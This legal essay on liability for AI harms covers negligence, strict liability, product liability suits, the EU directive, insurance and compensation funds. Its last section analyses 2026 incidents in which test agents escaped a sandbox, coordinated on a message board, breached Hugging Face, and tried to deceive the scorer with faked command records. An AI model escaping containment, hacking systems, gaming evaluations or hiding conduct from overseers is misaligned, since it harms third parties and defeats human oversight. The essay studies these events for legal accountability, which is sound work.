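### Ways to share liability and trace fault

Punitive damages can matter because dividing compensation by percentage of fault may leave each party with too little reason to take care. In the earlier example, a $2 million safeguard would prevent an expected loss of $5 million. If the developer expected a jury to assign it 33% of the fault, it would expect to pay $1.65 million in compensation for omitting the safeguard, so carelessness would save it money. Punitive damages could make up the difference, but they are too unpredictable for a company to factor in with any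 confidence.

Several scholars have proposed other ways to share the loss, mostly for self-driving cars. David Vladeck's "common enterprise" model, which Avery describes, would make the carmaker and its suppliers jointly and severally liable without proof of fault. The injured person would not have to identify the failed component, and the companies could split the cost among themselves. Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin would pay victims from a fund financed by manufacturers. Both schemes would make compensation much easier to get, but legislatures or courts would have to stop making it depend on carelessness.

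How much responsibility the user should bear is also an open question. Xuan Di, Xu Chen and Eric Talley used game theory, which models how people respond to one another's choices, to study how liability rules affect drivers and manufacturers. One concern is that human drivers may become less careful because automated cars make the road safer. A rule that always held the manufacturer liable could encourage this, while a rule that always held the driver liable would give the manufacturer less reason to design a safe handover of control.

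Omri Rachum-Twaig would keep negligence but define some of the duties in advance. For instance, companies would have to monitor their systems and be able to shut them down in an emergency, and a court would presume that a company that failed in any of these duties had been negligent. The hospital's lawyers could then argue about whether the developer had monitored the agent, which is easier to establish than whether a reasonable developer would have thought of a particular test. Victims could still bring an ordinary negligence claim against a company that had met these duties.

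Bryan Casey puts more faith in records. He argues that machines which log their own operation in detail can provide the evidence of who was at fault, and calls this "robot ipsa loquitur". But a log can record that the cleaning robot missed the pushchair without showing why. Records of how people built and changed the system would help to explain that. *Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors* (2026) recommends that developers prioritise provenance, which could help with dividing fault as well as finding it. In the hospital case, good provenance records might show whether the low ranking came from data that the developer had removed or from a setting that the hospital had changed.

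Provenance covers the system better than it covers the people working with it. To judge the people's part in an accident, a court could start from Wang and colleagues' point that an agent's configuration affects who can see, stop and undo its actions. The court could then go through the accident step by step and ask who could see what the agent was doing, who could have stopped it, and who decided how much power those people had.

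Suppose the developer sold the hospital's agent with automatic rescheduling switched on, and the hospital left it on. Both had a part in that decision, and either could have required a surgeon's approval for any change to an urgent case. A jury would have little reason to assign the coordinator much of the blame if it knew that the agent made 200 changes overnight and that she had ten minutes to review them, or three seconds for each. This is true even though she could see the new list and might appear to be the last person who could have saved the patient.

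## Liability without proof of carelessness

If the developer of the hospital's scheduling agent were strictly liable, the jury would not have to decide which tests a reasonable company would have run. Most of the arguments about cost, industry custom and hindsight would become irrelevant.

Under strict liability, the patient's family would still have to prove causation, but they would only have to show that she would probably have lived if the agent had ranked her correctly, without linking her death to a missing precaution. The $2 million safeguard would have prevented one accident in five. A developer that carelessly left it out could defeat every victim's negligence claim, but it would pay for all five accidents under strict liability.

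The rule also covers only harm that results from what makes the thing dangerous. The owner of a pet tiger must pay if it bites a visitor, however strong the cage was, but a visitor who trips over the sleeping tiger has to prove carelessness. For an AI agent that can hack, the rule might cover a computer break-in but not a fire in the data centre. Defendants can also argue that the victim knowingly accepted the danger or, in many states, that her own carelessness should reduce the award.

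### Weil's comparison with tigers and dynamite

The law professor Gabriel Weil wants strict liability for frontier AI. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares developing it to keeping a tiger or blasting with dynamite, which American courts treat as abnormally dangerous. According to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his longer article, the doctrine covers uncommon activities that create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. This test also includes foreseeability, but a judge considers it for the activity as a whole, so the victim's lawyers can spend much less time on whether anyone could have predicted the particular accident.

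*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) starts from the economic idea of an externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. Developers take risks with other people's lives and property, and they will take too many unless they have to pay for the harm they cause. Negligence law makes them pay only when a plaintiff can identify a reasonable precaution they failed to take. Courts don't treat the decision to build or release a system at all as a failure to take precautions, and reasonable care requires only well-established safety practices.

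Suppose a careful developer still expects to cause $20 million of harm that nobody knows how to prevent. A $3 million research project has a 25% chance of finding a way, so the research is worth $5 million on average. Under negligence law, the developer gains nothing from it, because it already owes nothing for harm that reasonable care would not prevent. A strictly liable developer would fund the research because it has to pay for that harm.

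It is less certain that courts would accept the comparison with tigers. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that judges consider how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, and how useful and common the activity is. Few companies train frontier models, which supports Weil's argument. But courts usually don't apply this kind of strict liability to a dangerous object after its maker has sold it, so it may not cover a scheduling agent that a hospital has bought and runs itself.

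The doctrine fits internal testing much better. Weil argues in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* that OpenAI's precautions were not obviously careless and still failed, and that the doctrine exists for this kind of danger, which remains despite precautions. A developer that tests a model's hacking skills with its safeguards lowered controls the model and knows why it is dangerous. The argument is weaker for AI development in general, since most AI systems cannot do anything comparable.

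Weil also discusses extending to AI the rule that employers pay for wrongs their staff commit at work, even if they hired and supervised those staff carefully. A nightclub must pay when its bouncer handles a customer too roughly at the door, but not when he leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. If the law treated an AI system as having duties of its own, its developer could be liable in the same way for misconduct in an assigned task. But Weil points out that a model pursuing a goal it had picked up in training against its developer's intentions would resemble the bouncer who left his post, so the developer might escape liability for the most worrying kind of failure.

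Bills in Rhode Island and New York would close much of that gap. As Weil describes them, the bills would make someone liable whenever an AI system does something that would be a tort if a human did it. The developer would be liable, however careful it was, if neither the user nor an intermediary that adapted the model intended the conduct or was careless about it. In the hospital case, the jury would ask whether a human scheduler who ranked the patient so low would have been careless. Jurors can answer that more easily than they can decide how a company should test a neural network. The comparison will be harder for tasks that no human does, such as rearranging 200 operations overnight.

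### The case for keeping existing law

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) opposes special rules for new technologies. He argues that the general law of torts, contracts and crime is as ready for AI as it was for the printing press and the elevator. Legislators who write rules for one technology have to guess how it will develop, and large companies are well placed to influence what they write. The rules tend to stay in force after the technology has changed.

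This objection applies more to a detailed AI statute than to Weil's comparison with tigers, because strict liability for dangerous activities is itself a general rule that judges developed. But Weil does want legislation. Courts cannot announce their rules in advance, and the first AI cases may take years to decide. Developers would have to expect liability now for it to affect what they build.

The worry about discouraging useful work is more serious. An agent might produce $30 million of benefits for patients, hospitals and its developer, including $8 million of profit for the developer, while causing $10 million of harm that no known precaution would prevent. Selling it would bring society a net gain of $20 million. A careful developer would keep its $8 million under negligence law, but under strict liability it would have to pay for the harm and would lose $2 million, so it would not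 sell the agent unless it could raise its price.

Weil argues that governments should reward such benefits directly, through grants, tax credits and prizes, rather than by letting developers leave their victims uncompensated. He adds that when developers can reduce harm cheaply, strict liability mostly pushes them to do so. That seems right in principle, and the patient's family should not have to finance an agent that helps others. But his proposal requires a government that can identify useful projects and pay for them, and Weil doubts that regulators understand frontier AI well.

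Erdélyi and Erdélyi object that strict liability avoids the problems of foreseeability and fault instead of solving them. This objection matters for the consistency of legal doctrine, but a victim is unlikely to mind if the court can still compensate her.

### When a court treats software as a product

Plaintiffs have begun to sue AI companies under product liability, a form of strict liability. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in a federal court in Florida over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, alleging that one of its chatbots had encouraged him. Her suit also named Google. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that she sought strict liability for harm to minors from "foreseeable use of such products".

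On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* proceed but dismissed one for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). Her order, discussed in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, not about ideas or expressions within it. A missing age check would count as a defect in the app.

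Lawyers disagree about how much the judge decided. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, says the question of product status remained open. The order goes further than that, but it does not bind other courts. As The Dispatch explains, a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective.

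The ruling also matters to companies that supply models to others. AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* discusses Google's possible liability as the maker of a component, its language model. If the developer of the hospital agent had built it on another company's model, the family might be able to sue both companies.

The next tests are a group of lawsuits against OpenAI, which Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated on 3 February 2026 as the California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) counts twelve of them. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, partly because of a "sycophantic design" that made it too eager to please. OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service", and product liability traditionally doesn't cover services.

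In October 2026, OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Florida's attorney general takes the opposite view, and his lawsuit of 1 June 2026 includes a strict liability claim against the company. The state would still have to prove that ChatGPT was unreasonably dangerous, so *Florida Just Pulled the Pin on AI Liability* (The National Law Review, 2026) exaggerates when it describes strict liability as a very low bar to clear.

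Design can be separated from expression well enough for age checks and parental controls, but the distinction is harder to draw inside a language model. Developers train the model to produce certain kinds of answer, so a sycophantic design shows up only in what the chatbot writes. If a court treated every answer as expression, plaintiffs could challenge very little in the model itself.

Some plaintiffs may not need a court to classify a platform as a product. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. Classification as a product is also not always enough for a claim to succeed. Mondaq describes a New York case against the gambling company DraftKings in which a federal court dismissed addiction claims because the state's product liability law requires a physical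 injury.

### How defect tests bring foreseeability back

A plaintiff who persuades the court that an AI system is a product must also prove it was defective. RAND describes two main American tests for a defective design. One compares the product with what consumers expect, and the other weighs its risks against its usefulness.

The parents suing in *Raine v. OpenAI*, one of the coordinated cases, rely on the consumer test. They argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Rane's point that people judge chatbots as if they were human may help such plaintiffs, because it suggests that customers expect better judgment from chatbots than they have. It would help the patient's family less, because the patient never chose the scheduling agent or knew how it worked,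 and ordinary people have no settled idea of how safely such an agent should rank patients.

The risk-utility test works much like the Hand formula, and in many states the jury considers only the foreseeable risks of the design. The family could propose, as a reasonable alternative, an agent that asks a surgeon to approve any delay to an urgent operation. Proposing a better neural network would be harder, because someone would have to build a differently trained one to find out how it would have ranked this patient.

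California's test for design defects helps plaintiffs considerably. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978), once a plaintiff shows that the design caused her injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The court also allowed juries to use hindsight, which counts as a bias in a negligence trial, when they decide whether a design carried too much preventable danger.

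Foreseeability also matters when someone else commits the harmful act. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI argued it could not have known what the gunman planned. That argument is still available under strict liability, because the plaintiffs must still connect the product to the shooting, and courts can treat an unforeseeable crime as breaking that connection.

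### The European Union's revised directive

European law has made producers strictly liable for defective products since 1985. American courts still disagree about whether software is a product, but the revised Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, lists it as one. That includes AI systems, even if customers only reach them over the internet, but not free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. If the patient had died in Lyon because of an agent the hospital bought in 2025, the old rules would normally apply, unless a later update had changed the agent so much that it counted as a new product.

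Victims can claim for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, as well as for damage to private property and data. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, a court must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable uses and how the product is affected by any ability to keep learning after release. Foreseeability therefore affects the European test too, although the victim never has to prove that the company was careless.

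The rules on proof matter most for AI. A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if the injury is typical of such a defect.

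A further presumption covers cases that are too technical to prove fully. If the claimant has received the company's evidence and still faces excessive difficulty proving her case, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption. This helps claimants greatly in countries whose courts normally require near certainty. The family's expert could use the logs to show that the agent probably mishandled the rare referral format, without explaining what happened inside the network. It is less clear whether a court could make the developer let the expert rerun the model, which may provide the best evidence.

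The most important exception is the development-risk defence. A company escapes liability if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect when it released the product, or while the product remained under its control. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant. The defence fails if running old referrals through the agent would have revealed the ranking error, even if the developer never thought to do it. A company that keeps updating its agent also has to keep up with new knowledge, because the product is still under its control.

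Courts will have to decide how specific the missing knowledge must be. In a 1995 case about a reusable mineral-water bottle that exploded and injured a child, Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected the defence because producers already knew that such bottles can crack, even if no inspection could have found a hairline crack in this one. If judges treat AI in the same way, a developer that knows models make unexplained errors could rarely rely on the defence. A court that asked whether anyone could have discovered the particular error would excuse developers far more often. The company has the burden of proof under either approach.

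Member states may also restrict the defence. Finland and Luxembourg excluded it entirely under the old directive, and the new directive lets governments keep such exclusions. They can add others only for specific kinds of product and in the public interest. An injured person's chances may therefore still depend on where she sues.

They will also depend on whether the country has passed its law on time. The directive takes effect through national legislation, which governments must have in place by 9 December 2026. Germany's justice ministry published a draft in September 2025, and the cabinet approved a bill that December. Delays are common in this field. France missed the deadline for the 1985 directive by almost ten years. When a government is late, a victim generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company, although courts must interpret existing national law to match it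 as far as they can.

The directive would not usually make the French hospital liable, because the hospital used the agent but did not make it. In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's proven carelessness had led to the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Ordinary national law therefore still governs a claim against the hospital.

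### When the company cannot pay

None of these rules solves the problem of a judgment-proof defendant, one that cannot pay the damages a court could award. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 0.1% risk of causing $100 billion of harm:

expected loss to society = 0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million

expected loss to the company = 0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million

A precaution that costs $50 million and removes the risk would leave society $50 million better off. But it would save the company only $10 million, so a company that cared only about money would refuse it. The precaution would pay for itself only if the company were worth at least $50 billion.

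Strict liability cannot fix this, and sometimes makes it worse. Suppose another precaution costs $8 million and halves the risk. Under strict liability, it would save the company only $5 million, half of its $10 million expected loss, so the company would not take it. Under a well-enforced negligence rule, the company would spend the $8 million because doing so would save it the whole $10 million, since a careful company owes nothing for the accidents that still happen. Strict liability may therefore work worse than negligence for harms a company cannot fully pay for, even if it works better for smaller ones.

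In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large to compensate. The most extreme of these might leave no functioning courts to hear a lawsuit.

### Punitive damages for a catastrophe that did not happen

Weil would make companies pay for these risks earlier, when a smaller accident reveals them. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial. It struggles to recruit volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Weil would give each participant another $20 million in punitive damages, so that the company pays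 for that risk too.

The award in this example is large enough only if a lawsuit like this one was certain to follow. If there was only a 10% chance that the system would cause a smaller accident first and lead to a successful claim, a company deciding whether to deploy it would expect to pay $200 million in punitive damages for a $2 billion risk. To make up the difference, the jury would have to award $20 billion, twice the amount that would bankrupt the company in the earlier example. Punitive damages therefore work best when smaller accidents are much more likely than catastrophes.

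Weil accepts a version of this limit, agreeing that his scheme would do little if companies expected few such warnings. Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. He would therefore award punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller harm would also have reduced the larger risk.

Weil's proposal faces considerable legal obstacles. Courts award punitive damages for malice or recklessness, not for ordinary carelessness, and have no precedent for basing them on injuries that never occurred. The award in Weil's example is 200 times the compensation, but the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards beyond a single-digit ratio would be constitutional. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than judges to make the change, but a statute could not remove the constitutional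 limit on the size of awards.

Jurors would also have to estimate the chance of something that did not happen. If they chose 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the award would be a tenth as large. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury at least knows how one system failed. That is true, but a regulator can revise a bad estimate the next year, while a company that has paid out billions may not recover.

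### When insurance reduces risk and when it only spreads it

A law could instead require developers to insure themselves before they put the public at risk. Weil suggests requiring more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities, starting when a company first uses a model internally. Even a developer with an optimistic founder would have to wait until it convinced a more cautious party, either an insurer or its own investors, that the system was safe enough.

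Insurance can also make companies less careful, because the insurer pays for their accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has a stake in the answer, but he also reports cases where insurers failed.

Insurers can reduce harm by basing each customer's premium on its own risk, requiring it to pay part of any loss, inspecting its work and refusing to cover customers who ignore safety rules. Some also pay for safety research. In other cases, insurers have underpriced risks to win customers, accepted superficial compliance as proof of safety, or encouraged companies to hide information that could create liability.

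The $50 million precaution shows how much depends on the terms:

| Arrangement | What the precaution saves the company | Would it pay $50 million? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $10 million | No |
| Liability and cover both capped at $16 billion, premium matched to risk | $16 million | No |
| $100 billion of cover, same premium for every developer | Nothing | No |
| $100 billion of cover, premium matched to risk | $100 million | Yes |

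The third arrangement would compensate every victim but prevent no accidents. The fourth would also prevent accidents, but it requires an insurer that can pay $100 billion and distinguish a 0.1% risk from a much smaller one. An insurer can't estimate that risk from the incident archives, which rarely record how often people used a system safely.

The $16 billion is roughly the cover available after an American nuclear accident. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires nuclear operators to insure themselves and caps their liability, which leaves the public with the largest losses. Weil objects to using this model for AI because regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. He argues that developers should therefore bear the cost of the worst outcomes.

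Trout expects insurers to help most with catastrophic accidents that hurt people who aren't the company's customers. Insurers can add less when a product hurts customers, because customers already punish the company. For example, hospitals would probably stop buying an AI agent that had killed a patient, and insurance for its developer would mainly spread the cost. Customers don't have the same reason to watch for an attack on a power grid.

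He doubts that the market will provide such insurance on its own, because ordinary policies usually exclude catastrophes. He proposes a narrow mandate covering only catastrophic risks from a few major developers, preferably through a mutual, an insurer the developers would own together. Each developer would have a reason to check the others, since one company's disaster would cost them all. He would prohibit pure captives, subsidiaries through which a company insures only itself, because they bring in no outside money or judgment. But a mutual whose members all build similar models might face several claims from one shared flaw, and its members might prefer low premiums to strict inspections. Someone outside the industry would still have to check its prices.

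### Funds paid for by the industry

Erdélyi and Erdélyi instead focus on the victims. They propose a compensation fund modelled on the schemes that protect customers when a bank fails. The fund would supplement the courts and pay victims quickly when a lawsuit would be hopeless, too expensive or too uncertain.

A fund of this kind would help the patient's family if the developer were bankrupt or had a good development-risk defence. Its effect on safety depends on how it collects the money. If ten developers share the cost equally and one of them creates the whole $100 million expected loss, removing the risk would save that developer only $10 million, the same amount as if it were judgment-proof. The other nine would save the remaining $90 million. Matching contributions to each company's risk would solve this, but the fund's manager would then have to measure those risks as accurately as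 an insurer would.

The American vaccine injury programme, which Congress created in 1986, taxes each dose at a flat rate for every disease the vaccine prevents. It pays victims without requiring proof that the manufacturer was careless. The tax gives manufacturers almost no reason to make a vaccine safer, but federal regulators examine every vaccine before it goes on sale. Frontier AI models have no comparable approval process in the United States, so a flat-rate fund would compensate victims but do little to change developers' incentives.

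## The AI agent breaches of 2026 as a legal test

In July 2026, a real accident raised the same legal questions as the hypothetical hospital death. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody at OpenAI wanted them to. OpenAI and outside investigators have since published much more about the breach than an injured party usually knows before suing.

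### From escape to disclosure

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. It had switched off the filters that normally stop dangerous hacking to measure the models' full ability. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but let the agents install software through a service inside its research network. The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that carried out most of the attack.

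According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents reached the internet on 8 July by exploiting weaknesses in that service, including one nobody had known about. They also used the service to leave messages for one another. On 10 July an agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face login details exposed online, and over the next three days agents broke into the company's systems. They ran code on 41 servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories.

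Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were behind it. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, contacted the company to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity in their own network, where agents gained administrator access to a research cluster the same day. The staff linked the activity to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, and OpenAI disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

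OpenAI then let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spend six days on its premises studying what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks. They had found a way to produce the right answers without doing the work, but wrote in their reasoning that the scoring software would probably check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, but OpenAI's scorer did not check how answers were produced, so the attack gained them nothing.

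A court would need more than this report. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from it, although the investigators wrote that, apart from omissions they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledged that their wish not to deter other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of their editing. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not published the instructions it gave the agents. Jurors would want to read those instructions to see whether OpenAI had told the agents to stay within the test.

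### Breaches at other companies

Anthropic searched its own hacking tests and eventually found four break-ins. Meta said one of its models had hacked another company during a test, and blamed Irregular for a setup mistake that gave the model internet access, according to an explainer in Cyprus Mail. Irregular also supplied the test environments in the three incidents Anthropic reported in July. Google has also disclosed unauthorised access during a cybersecurity test, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*.

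More cases involving OpenAI came to light after July. In June, one of its agents had got into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) also mentions a May attack on RubyGems, a public software library.

A plaintiff would have to argue carelessness differently in each case. Anthropic and Meta could have checked whether their contractor, Irregular, had blocked internet access. OpenAI had tried to block it, so the argument there concerns how it monitored the agents and responded when they misbehaved. In the Anthropic and Meta cases, a victim might also sue both the AI company and Irregular, and each could claim against the other.

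### What OpenAI knew before 8 July

The table separates what OpenAI's staff had noticed from what the company worked out later. Only the middle column shows what OpenAI knew when it restarted the tests.

| Date in 2026 | What staff knew at the time | What the investigation added |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | No reported sighting | An agent with an impossible task had tried and failed to reach the internet; others had begun leaving messages |
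| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Agents had shared ways of getting out; some had used exposed Hugging Face login details |
| 26–27 June | An alert led responders to agents using the service as a message board and a route through the network; on-call staff let the test continue | Agents had taken administrator control of the service on 26 June |
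| 4–6 July | The service crashed; staff found the takeover, shut the service down, blocked the known weaknesses and warned its maker | The research model had trained while the message board and internet access were available |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the hacking tests | Training had sometimes rewarded the research model for cheating |

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote "should have". A plaintiff would quote the summary, since American courts generally admit a party's own statements as evidence against it. OpenAI would reply that both sentences refer to "the benefit of hindsight".

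The company also says that the leaders who handled the incident on 5 July didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant. This is probably a weak excuse, because American law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in doing their jobs, and OpenAI's on-call staff had known about the board since 27 June.

### Negligence

The OpenAI staff who saw agents reach the internet and take over an internal system could have anticipated the general danger that agents would break into someone else's system, even without knowing the route. OpenAI's best argument on foreseeability is that the agents escaped in July through a flaw nobody knew about, after staff had blocked the earlier routes. But the company was running the test to find out whether its models could discover and exploit flaws, so it had little reason to be surprised when they found one.

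There is some evidence on the other side. One of the three outside investigators, who had no reason to make excuses for OpenAI, titled her own essay about the case *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Her surprise doesn't settle the point, because a person can be surprised by 700 agents working together and still have expected a smaller break-in.

On breach, Weil wrote in July that Hugging Face's strongest argument would be OpenAI's decision to relax the models' safeguards, but he doubted that the decision was unreasonable. OpenAI's August report gives a plaintiff better arguments. The company could have stopped the test on 27 June, or waited longer before restarting it on 7 July. It also had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, which it used on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. Under the Hand formula,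 it is hard to justify leaving out a precaution the company had already built and used elsewhere.

OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have called in its security team more than a day before the breach. This looks like an admission about cause as well as carelessness, but it leaves two gaps. OpenAI used what it learned from the breach to improve its monitors, so the system it was running in August may have been better than the one available in July, which is the version a court would have to test. The plaintiff would also have to show that the security team would have stopped the agents, even though the on-call staff who received an alert on 27 June did not.

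OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's standard instructions and controls could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test by a factor of more than 100, but this finding is less useful to a plaintiff than it seems. A hundredfold reduction would have left about seven of the 700 attackers. Those seven might never have organised themselves, or one of them might have found the exposed login details anyway. Adding the controls could also have defeated the purpose of the test, which was meant to measure what the models could do without them.

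Damage may be the hardest element for Hugging Face to prove. The company lost some confidential data and had to pay for a clean-up, but nobody was hurt. American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. In 2019 the Supreme Court of California applied that rule to businesses that lost income because of a large gas leak near Los Angeles. Hugging Face would have to persuade a court that breaking into its servers damaged its property.

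### Treating the agent as an employee

Under vicarious liability, an employer is legally responsible for wrongs its staff commit at work. Weil points out that OpenAI would have been liable on this basis if a human employee had hacked Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise. The doctrine does not currently apply to AI systems because they are not employees and have no legal duties of their own to break.

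Weil thinks OpenAI would probably be liable if the law recognised such duties, because the models were pursuing the high score that OpenAI had asked for. He wrote before the investigators' report came out, and some of its evidence complicates his argument. The agents were trying to deceive OpenAI's scorer. They researched ways to alter the records of their work, and the investigators found faked commands in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Some agents risked failing their tasks to gather information for the group. An employee who falsifies records to fool the boss is not obviously serving the boss's interests, and in many states that would help the employer's defence.

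Weil's conclusion would probably hold in California, where courts ask more broadly whether the wrong was a typical risk of the employer's business. Unauthorised hacking is surely a typical risk of testing how well agents can hack. Comparing agents to employees would help victims less if the agent had abandoned its task entirely.

### Intent in federal computer-crime law

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes anyone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation, and allows some victims to sue. OpenAI's staff didn't intend the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, though the agents' reasoning reads more like intent. One wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused, but carried on after another agent told it to go ahead. But Weil notes that Congress wrote the Act for people. According to Cyprus Mail, several law firms have told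 clients that no court has decided how to establish intent when an AI program causes an intrusion.

A federal appeals court ruled in August that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in its claim that Perplexity, an AI company, had broken the Act by sending agents into customers' accounts. Those agents were acting for human users, so the ruling gives little guidance on agents that enter accounts nobody told them to enter.

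A plaintiff might try to combine the agents' awareness with the company's control over them. Accepting this would be a considerable step for a court, because it would turn a statute about deliberate hacking into something close to vicarious liability. Ryan Calo, who devised the example of the car in the garage, thinks criminal charges would probably fail. In The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, he says a company would have to be at least reckless, which he explains as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and going ahead anyway. The staff had just blocked every weakness they knew of, so they were not substantially certain that a crime would occur.

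### The suit filed in September

Hugging Face was the natural plaintiff, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said on 31 July that the company would not take legal action at that time. On 29 September a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI and its foundation in San Francisco Superior Court. Constantin cites a CNBC report that the suit appears to be the first public case seeking to hold a developer liable for harm caused by its rogue AI systems.

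LASST relies on California's computer-access law, section 502 of the Penal Code. The law covers anyone who "knowingly" and without permission enters a computer system or causes someone or something else to do so. The part about causing access fits a company whose software did the hacking. LASST also alleges that OpenAI took data and introduced harmful code, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

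It is hard to say whether OpenAI acted "knowingly", because it knew that it was running the agents but apparently didn't know that they had entered Hugging Face's systems until a week after the attack. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports LASST's argument that the agents acted knowingly and that OpenAI's staff caused the access with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness". Courts usually find wilful blindness when someone strongly suspects a fact and deliberately avoids confirming it. The decision to let the test continue on 27 June gives LASST's argument some support. But when staff found the takeover in July, they investigated it and shut the service down, which counts against wilful blindness. Forgetting to run a monitor is careless, but it would be wilful blindness only if someone had deliberately left the monitor off to avoid knowing.

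Only the owner or lessee of the computer or data can sue for damages under section 502, so LASST sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law. That law lets private parties who have lost money or property challenge business practices that break other laws or are unfair. LASST says its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to briefing regulators, other organisations and the public about the breach. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health* (2023), the Supreme Court of California accepted staff time as a sufficient loss if an organisation spends it responding to a threat to its existing mission and not preparing for the lawsuit. OpenAI will therefore probably question the purpose of the briefings.

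LASST wants a court order forbidding OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation, including through its agents. It argues that OpenAI's agents will probably break out again without such an order. It does not ask for damages, which the Unfair Competition Law wouldn't give it. If OpenAI did not act knowingly in July, the same events could happen again without violating the order. An order to monitor every hacking test and stop it after a serious alert would be easier to enforce, though judges are often reluctant to supervise a company's engineering. LASST also seeks a ban on unfair practices that threaten serious public harm, which might cover careless testing but is much vaguer.

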